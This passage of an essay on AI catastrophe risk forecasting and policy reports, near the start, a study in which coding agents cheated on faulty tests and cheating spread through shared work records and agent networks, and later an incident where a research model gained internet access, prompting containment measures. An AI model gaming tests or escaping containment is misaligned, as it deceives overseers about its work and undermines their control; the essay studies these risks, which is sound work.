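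Agents can also cause one another to fail. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that returns the answer the faulty test expects. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their work. When the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

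Catching cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

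Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may come from differences between problems, because on a second problem none of the agents cheated. Behaviour also depended on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

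These were programming puzzles, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case from real use in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents, though it is unclear how strongly.

The important number in any such spread is $r$, the average number of further failures each failure directly causes. The table assumes that the actual number varies randomly around $r$ (following a Poisson distribution) and that there are always more agents to affect.

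| r | Average total per initial failure | Chance that the total exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 70 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 1.0 | Infinite | 8% |

At $r = 1$ the totals follow a power law with ξ = 2, a slightly fatter tail than Clauset fitted to wars. A company that lets its agents read more of one another's work could therefore change the shape of the tail without changing the model. A tail fitted to incidents from before the change would then badly underestimate the risk.

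### Attackers who look for the weakest point

Some probabilities are also endogenous, meaning that they depend on how people respond to the risk, including to published estimates of it. Attackers are the simplest example, because they can study the defences before they choose a target.

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted the methods that engineers use to assess reactor risks. Analysts multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it would succeed and by its consequences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that terrorists, unlike pumps and valves, can use the analysts' results. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the list may avoid the top two because defenders will be ready for them, avoid the bottom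 two because they probably won't work, and choose the third. The top two then have a probability of zero. Another attacker, who doesn't know what will work, may choose the top attack because the experts ranked it first, which makes the ranking correct whatever they put there.

Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the death toll of one plan to 100,000, or of both to 200,000. Protecting only against B looks best, since B is more likely to work.

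But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of success. Protecting only against B now leaves an expected 180,000 deaths, while protecting against both leaves 144,000. The defender's probabilities were accurate given what the defender knew, but the attacker also knew whether B would work.

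Past attack data can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox invent a record in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of type B attacks did, so A looks like the weak point. When they separate the attackers by skill, the ranking reverses:

| | Type A succeeded | Type B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary attackers | 5% | 10% |

B was easier for both groups, but it looked harder because nearly all the elite attackers had chosen A. If the defender strengthens A and the attackers move to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. A log of attempts to misuse a chatbot could hide the same pattern if skilled users have so far concentrated on one kind of attack.

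Brown and Cox's critics replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. That seems right, although the examples prove only that a careful estimate *can* mislead, not that it usually does. Information can also discourage attackers. If the attacker in the example could test both plans, there would be a 28% chance that the attacker would find that neither worked and so not attack.

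The number of possible weaknesses matters more for AI than any single failure rate. Suppose a system has 100 possible weaknesses, each with an independent 1% chance of being open. Someone who tries one at random succeeds 1% of the time, but the success rate rises to 63% if they can check them all before choosing.

### Precautions that everyone takes at once

Danger can also grow without an attacker, when many people protect themselves in the same way. In *Endogenous risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) argue that financial markets suffer most from shocks that arise and grow inside the market, such as the 1987 stock market crash and the 1998 crisis at Long-Term Capital Management.

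Suppose a bank has a rule that it must sell shares whenever its value-at-risk gets too high. A fall in prices raises the bank's measured risk, so it sells, and its sales push prices down a little more. Let each 1% fall lead to sales that cause a further fall of 0.09%. If only one bank follows the rule, an initial fall of 1% ends at about 1.1%. If ten such banks follow it, each 1% fall causes a further 0.9%, and the total is

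$$\frac{1\%}{1 - 0.9} = 10\%.$$

The rule is prudent for each bank alone, but it makes the market much more dangerous when all of them adopt it.

London's Millennium Bridge had a physical version of this problem. Soon after the footbridge opened in June 2000, its operators had to close it because it swayed alarmingly. When it moved slightly, pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which brought them into step with one another and made it sway more. The sideways pushes of 1,000 people walking independently mostly cancel out, typically adding up to about 32 times one person's push, but they add up to 1,000 times one person's push when everyone walks in step. Once the crowd was large enough, people were almost certain to fall into step, though an engineer who assumed they walked independently would have thought this practically impossible. The Systemic Risk Centre at the London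 School of Economics uses the bridge to explain how a market becomes unstable when traders' actions stop cancelling out.

Low perceived risk can be dangerous too. An LSE article on the centre's work describes how the calm before the 2008 financial crisis encouraged people to take more risk, until the system was so fragile that a crisis became inevitable. A statistical bound based on those quiet years would have been lowest just before the crash. *The myth of the riskometer* (Danielsson, 2009) adds that using a risk model immediately changes the financial system it is supposed to describe. Even a forecast of value-at-risk for IBM shares, which may be the easiest exercise, was accurate only to within about 30%.

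AI could produce similar problems. Suppose thousands of hospitals and power companies rely on the same AI model, and each sensibly plans to switch it off after a serious warning. If they all do so in the same hour, the shutdown may cause more harm than the fault that prompted the warning. The probability of this depends on how many of them have the same plan, so no single hospital can estimate it from its own records.

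### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can itself cause people to act. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. Imagine that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% if nobody issues a warning, and that people take more precautions when the announced risk, $a$, is higher. Let the true risk be

$$R(a) = 0.2\left(1 - \frac{0.8\,a}{a + 0.05}\right).$$

Precautions can remove at most 80% of the risk in this example, and an announcement of 5% achieves half of that reduction.

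| Announced risk | True risk after people respond |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17.3% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 7.2% |

A forecaster who correctly calculates that the risk is 20% without a warning, and announces that figure, turns out to be wrong because the announcement cuts the risk to 7.2%. A forecaster who announces 1% is much further off. Only a forecast of about 9.5% is self-consistent, meaning that it is still true after people have responded to it. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) describes market risk in the same way, as the level at which people's beliefs about risk lead them to act in ways that produce that same level of risk.

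The self-consistent forecast is accurate, but announcing 100% would keep people safest, reducing the risk to 4.8%. A forecaster who cares mainly about safety therefore has a reason to exaggerate, at least until people notice and stop responding. Anyone who suspects this has to guess how much of a published number is meant as a warning.

Some situations have no self-consistent forecast. Suppose a government will ban a dangerous kind of AI if the announced risk is 5% or more, and the ban would cut the risk from 10% to 1%. Any forecast of 5% or more triggers the ban and is then too high, while any lower forecast leaves the risk at 10% and is too low. More data or a better forecaster wouldn't help, because the problem is the sudden change in policy at 5%. If the government instead tightened its rules gradually, so that the risk fell linearly from 10% to 1% as the announced figure rose from 4%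 to 6%, a forecast of about 5.1% would be self-consistent.

There can also be more than one self-consistent forecast. Suppose that any forecast below 5% keeps developers calm and the risk at 2%, while a higher one starts a panicked race to build AI first, which raises the risk to 15%. A published forecast of either 2% or 15% would then be correct, and the forecaster's choice between them would determine the risk.

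An upper bound is easier to keep true than an exact forecast. In the first example, any announced ceiling of 9.5% or more holds. But a ceiling of 5% would encourage people to relax, and the true risk would then be 12%. In the race example, an announced ceiling of 10% would alarm people, and the true risk would then exceed 10%.

### A pause in training

AI companies already respond to danger in ways that change later risk. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

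This was a response to an incident rather than a forecast, but it makes prediction just as difficult. An escape rate calculated from OpenAI's records before 20 September describes conditions that no longer exist. Suppose someone in early September had estimated a 10% chance that a model in training would cause serious damage online by the end of the year. If no damage happens, we can't tell whether the estimate was too high or the new containment prevented the damage. Leaving such cases out of a forecaster's score would also be unfair, because companies are most likely to step in when the danger is real.

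### Forecasts for each possible response

The best way to handle these problems is to forecast the risk separately for each way people might respond. In the example of the ban, a forecaster can put the risk at 10% without a ban and 1% with one. Both numbers stay true whatever anyone announces, and the government can compare them to see how much the ban would reduce the risk.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) applies this approach to human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 skilled generalist forecasters, to estimate the annual risk in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

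Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a separate scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

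One of the conditions was soon met. Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Someone who held both median views, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the test, must have given that condition no more than a 20% chance, or the overall risk would have been above 0.3%. Once the condition was met, the 0.3% forecast was out of date, but the 1.5% forecast still had a clear meaning and showed how much to revise the overall risk, which an unconditional forecast alone couldn't have done.

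The risk isn't necessarily 1.5% now, because experts who imagined AI passing the test may also have imagined other advances that would usually come with it, and those may not have happened. It is also harder to check whether the influenza scenario has come true. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) finds that people with limited biology training can reach or exceed expert level with help from language models. But the tasks were done on computers, and making a live virus requires practical laboratory skill.

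The Forecasting Research Institute also collects conditional forecasts from the language models in AIRO. Each model first predicted the highest score that any AI would have on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months later. It then forecast the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030, assuming a score that, by its own estimate, had only a 25% chance of being exceeded. The combined forecast rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The increase is small, but the assumed growth in ability is only moderately faster than expected. Greenblatt's forecast for this year shows that progress can be much faster.

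Conditional forecasts still don't give the overall risk, which also depends on how likely each condition is. In the influenza scenario, the risk is about 0.8% if there is a 50% chance that companies and governments adopt both safeguards, and about 0.5% if there is a 90% chance. A frightening forecast may make adoption more likely, so it can change the overall risk even if it doesn't change the risk under each condition.

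The condition in a conditional forecast can also be evidence about how dangerous AI is. Suppose AI is very dangerous in 20% of possible worlds, where the risk of catastrophe is 30% without a ban and 10% with one, and governments always ban it. In the other 80% of worlds, the risk is 1% and governments see no need for a ban. A correct forecast would then be 10% given a ban and 1% given no ban, which makes bans look harmful even though they lower the risk in the dangerous worlds. To learn what a ban does, we have to compare the risk with and without one in the same world. Forecasters may not notice whether they are estimating the effect of a ban or the risk in worlds where a ban happens.

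A forecast that assumes certain safeguards must still allow for attackers who look for ways around those safeguards, possibly after reading about them. We also can't score forecasts that assume safeguards other than the ones that end up in place. By the end of 2028, we will know only whether an epidemic happened under the actual safeguards.

An upper bound that holds whatever people do must be at least as high as the risk under their worst possible response. That would be 10% in the ban example and 15% in the race example. We know every response and its effect in those examples because we made them up. For AI, we would need a bound for each response that companies, governments and attackers might choose, including responses nobody has tried yet.

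## Making decisions without a trustworthy bound

Governments have to decide how strictly to regulate AI before anyone can bound the risk under each policy, and doing nothing is also a decision. People disagree about whether the published probabilities of worst-case outcomes should influence these decisions.

### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policy that places heavy burdens on people therefore needs a justification that those people can examine. Their example is a restriction on the open release of AI models, which would impose a definite loss on people who benefit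 from open models to reduce a speculative risk.

They next claim that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by citing the frequency of similar past events, by deriving it from a reliable theory, or by showing a record of accurate forecasts. They argue that AI extinction has no similar past events and no theory comparable to the physics of asteroids, and that forecasting records can't show whether someone is good at predicting very rare events. The scoring calculation showed that this last claim is too strong for risks near 1%. If all three fail, they conclude, nobody can give the public the justification it is owed, so governments shouldn't use the probabilities to restrict AI.

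Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is narrower than their essay's title suggests, since they don't object to these forecasts as research or to companies using them for private decisions. They also put the burden of proof on advocates of restrictions. They say these advocates must answer every concern about upward bias because they cite high estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss possible underestimation.

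Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how officials would use the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her estimate of 15% as techno-optimistic, although they would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. If officials multiply even a 1% risk by billions of lives, the expected loss can seem to justify stopping AI development.

### Refusing a number still implies one

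A product manager at Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on estimates too. They recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates" but don't give the range, and they say restricting AI would probably *increase* the risk of extinction but don't say by how much. A reader commented under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

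An example in the Metaculus reply also shows, by accident, why explicit numbers are useful. A hypothetical person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to 1 in 1,000 after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk already contributes 1 in 100,000, ten times the person's total. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had only called each event "very unlikely".

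Karger, who ran the 2022 tournament with Tetlock and others, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that officials already rely on unstated forecasts. Participants in congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. Published forecasts let people say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters, and why. Economists have used regular surveys of inflation forecasts in this way since the 1960s.

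But Karger accepts that officials find it easier to act on analysts' explanations than on a "black box number" from strangers, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise. Even an accurate number may not be enough. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government couldn't decide from an accurate 5% estimate of extinction risk whether to protect power grids, biology laboratories or the computers that train AI.

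Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey median can't justify a restriction by itself, but any choice about how much to spend on safety implies a view of the risk, as their critics point out. Sometimes a rough view is enough. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) doesn't claim to know the probability, but calculates that if mathematicians could reduce it by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. If the 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, this calculation doesn't require an estimate of the total risk, but it does require an estimate of how much mathematicians can achieve, and the evidence for that is no better than the evidence for the total risk.

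The result also depends on whose lives count. Someone who includes eight quadrillion possible future people would calculate that reducing the risk by one in a billion saves the same eight million lives in expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should outweigh everything else.

### When the expected loss has no limit

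In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman proved that something similar can happen without counting future generations. He called the result the dismal theorem. It combines an assumption about the value of money to poor people with an assumption about limited data.

An extra dollar matters more to someone who has less. In the standard formula, if consumption falls to a fraction $c$ of today's level, an extra unit of consumption is worth $c^{-\eta}$ times as much as today, where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. With $\eta = 2$, which Weitzman considers plausible, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth.

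The other assumption is that we have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from a finite amount of data. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, the true spread may be larger than our sample suggests. Once we allow for this, our forecast has a power-law tail. Let $x = -\ln c$ measure how far consumption falls. Far into the tail, the contribution of each $x$ to the expected value of an extra unit is roughly proportional to

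$$\frac{e^{\eta x}}{x^{m}},$$

where $m$ is larger when we have more data. With $\eta = 2$ and $m = 10$, this contribution shrinks until $x = 5$, where consumption is 1/148 of today's level. Beyond that it grows without limit, so the total is infinite. If more data raised $m$ to 100, the turning point would move to $x = 50$, but no finite amount of data would remove it. (The infinite averages discussed earlier required ξ of at least 1. Here a thinner tail is enough, because the harm grows exponentially with $x$.)

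Taken literally, the theorem means that society should give up almost anything for a guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman avoids an infinite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation in effect ends, but the answer then depends on that minimum. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% of today's consumption makes an extra unit in the worst case 100 times as valuable, and we have little basis for choosing between the two minimums.

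Weitzman concludes that we shouldn't treat small, imprecise probabilities as zero, but admits that his "generalized precautionary principle" might freeze all progress if people took it too literally. He lists "runaway computer systems" among the possible catastrophes, but considers climate change more worrying.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to both assumptions. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend \$10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which nobody would accept. He also argues that the tail has to be *very* fat for the expected loss to be infinite. In his simpler version, where consumption itself has a power-law tail, $\eta$ must exceed 1 plus the tail's exponent. From falls in national output between 1950 and 2007, he estimates exponents of roughly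 2.4 to 4.5, so $\eta$ would have to be at least 3.4, well above Weitzman's 2. However, those countries could still trade with the rest of the world, so their recoveries are weak evidence about a global collapse.

Nordhaus also points out that Weitzman's model contains no policy. If nothing can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, for example, the enormous damage they would do doesn't affect what we should do. Millner's *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) answers this by adding a policy that makes the worst outcomes less likely. With a commonly used formula for climate damage, the expected loss is still infinite for any $\eta$ above 1.5, even if carbon dioxide stabilises at twice its pre-industrial level.

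But Millner agrees with Nordhaus that we shouldn't treat any outcome as infinitely bad. If the worst outcome is finitely bad, the expected loss is finite, and we have to decide how bad a catastrophe is. That is partly an ethical question, so better tail estimates can't answer it. For extinction caused by AI, that judgment affects the decision as much as the probability does.

### Four ways to decide

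Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and a government values the loss at \$400 trillion, or \$500,000 a life. The government believes the probability of this catastrophe over the next decade is between 0.1% and 10%. It can do nothing, require safeguards that cost \$4 trillion and halve the risk, or ban the most dangerous systems, which costs \$18 trillion and removes 90% of the risk. The table shows the total expected cost of each option in trillions of dollars, including the expected loss from the remaining risk.

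| Probability without action | Do nothing | Safeguards | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **0.4** | 4.2 | 18.0 |
| 1% | **4** | 6 | 18.4 |
| 5% | 20 | **14** | 20 |
| 10% | 40 | 24 | **22** |

**Expected value.** The government can choose one probability and take the cheapest option in that row, but it is hard to know which row to choose. The middle of the range is 1% on a logarithmic scale, which favours doing nothing, and about 5% on an ordinary scale, which favours safeguards. If the government has a belief about how likely each value is, it should use the average weighted by that belief. For example, if it spreads its belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so that a value below 1% is as likely as one above, the average is about 2.1%. Safeguards are then slightly cheaper, at \$8.3 trillion compared with \$8.6 trillion.

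**Worst case.** A cautious government can look only at the bottom row, and would choose the ban. This rule needs no average, but the choice depends entirely on the top of the range. If the government lowered the top from 10% to 8%, it would choose safeguards instead. The rule therefore needs a trustworthy upper bound, which we don't have.

A variant, minimax regret, compares each option with the best one for the same probability. It favours safeguards, which are never more than \$3.8 trillion worse than the best option, while doing nothing can be \$18 trillion worse and a ban \$17.6 trillion worse. However, this rule also relies on the ends of the range.

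**Break-even probability.** Instead of estimating the risk, the government can calculate how high it would have to be for a precaution to pay. If the precaution costs $C$ and removes a share $r$ of the risk of a loss $L$, the break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{C}{rL}.$$

For the safeguards, this is 4/(0.5 × 400), or 2%, so people only have to argue about whether the risk is above 2%. They may not have to argue about cheap precautions at all. A reporting rule that cost \$10 billion and removed a twentieth of the risk would break even at 0.05%, which is below every estimate in the range.

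But $r$ is often as uncertain as the risk. If the safeguards removed only 5% of the risk instead of half, the break-even probability would rise from 2% to 20%. Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains that $r$ is hard to estimate for AI because companies already try to make their systems controllable to satisfy customers, so it is unclear what would happen without precautions. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, $r$ is negative and no probability would justify the restrictions.

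**Capability triggers.** The government can also commit now to requiring safeguards if tests find a particular dangerous ability. The sceptics in the 2023 follow-up saw a 1% chance that testers would find a self-copying AI system, and would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if they did.

With those figures, the sceptics would still oppose the safeguards after the finding, because they would put the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, below the 2% break-even point. The safeguards would cost them \$4 trillion for a benefit they value at \$2 trillion. But they see only a 1% chance of the finding, so agreeing to the trigger in advance has an expected net cost to them of \$20 billion. People who expect the finding get protection in the situation they fear. The two groups can therefore accept the same commitment without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

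A trigger works only if tests detect the ability early enough and the government keeps its promise. An analysis for the California Assembly quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that waiting for stronger evidence could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". People can also dispute whether a company has reached its trigger, as METR's reviewers did with Anthropic's July models.

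### What the law requires

Current rules rely more on procedures and triggers than on a maximum probability. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, developers must consider four kinds of risk by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also model and estimate these risks.

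The Code calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define them and that experts don't agree on what they are. Two developers could therefore use different methods, reach very different probabilities, and both claim to comply. The Code allows developers to use a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. For the most severe outcomes, that would require the kind of bound nobody has yet produced.

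California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. According to an earlier analysis for the California Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards. The bill applies these duties to developers with annual revenues above \$500 million and counts more than 50 deaths or \$1 billion in damage as catastrophic.

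A company could comply with SB 53 while accepting a risk that most people would find intolerable, but it would have to publish its approach, so others could criticise it. The state can also punish a company that breaks its own published rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the maximum penalty is \$1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the company's annual revenue.

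### Numerical targets

Aviation and nuclear regulators set maximum probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate we would expect two accidents so far, and there have been three major ones, so the record is long enough to check whether the benchmark is roughly realistic.

Civil aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours applies to aircraft systems, but regulators don't ask manufacturers to prove a failure probability for the software in them, because testing can't establish one that low. Regulators instead require a stricter development process for software whose faults would be more dangerous. This approach is a closer precedent for AI than the billion-hour target, although engineers can check aircraft software against a written specification, while a language model's behaviour comes largely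 from training.

Anyone setting a numerical target for AI would also have to decide whose risk it limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death as roughly the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public, and considers one in a million broadly acceptable. The expert panel's median estimate of 2% for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 implies an average risk for each person of about 1 in 12,000 a year, just within the British limit. But under a limit on individual risk, 800 million deaths at once count the same as 800 million deaths in separate accidents, and most people would consider the single catastrophe far worse.

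Jackson and colleagues describe two approaches to thresholds for AI. The first would use a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds and update estimates as test results arrive. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events with a probability for each link, and experts find it hard to provide the reliable probabilities this approach would need. The second draws on the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban these weapons outright instead of setting an acceptable probability of harm. For example, a government could ban AI systems that copy themselves without permission, without estimating how often they would cause a disaster. It would still have to judge that the danger outweighed the drawbacks of the ban.

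### Losses that insurers can't price

Insurers can deal with an uncertain tail more simply, by limiting what they pay. If a policy pays at most \$10 million, the insurer's average loss is finite even if society's is infinite. The insurer needs to know how often customers will claim, but not how bad the worst disaster could be.

Shared failures are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 such policies to companies that use the same AI model, and expects 1% of the companies to claim the full amount each year. The expected cost is \$100 million a year, but if a single flaw affects every customer, the insurer owes \$10 billion. Charging each company a slightly higher premium wouldn't help much, because the claims would all arrive together.

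Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the insurance-data company Verisk to exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the loss with the companies that use AI or the people they harm, without reducing the danger.

Governments have stepped in when insurers withdrew from other risks. Many American insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the largest losses. For nuclear accidents, private insurers pay first, reactor operators share the next layer of costs, and the law caps their total liability. A similar scheme could compensate victims of a large AI accident even if nobody knew its exact probability. But if developers expected the government to pay for the worst losses, they would have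 less reason to prevent them.

We can't learn much about the most extreme AI outcomes from insurance premiums either. A company can't lose more than it owns, so once a disaster would bankrupt it, a larger one costs its shareholders nothing extra. An insurer that would fail after \$50 billion in claims has no financial reason to distinguish a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people from one that kills 800 million.
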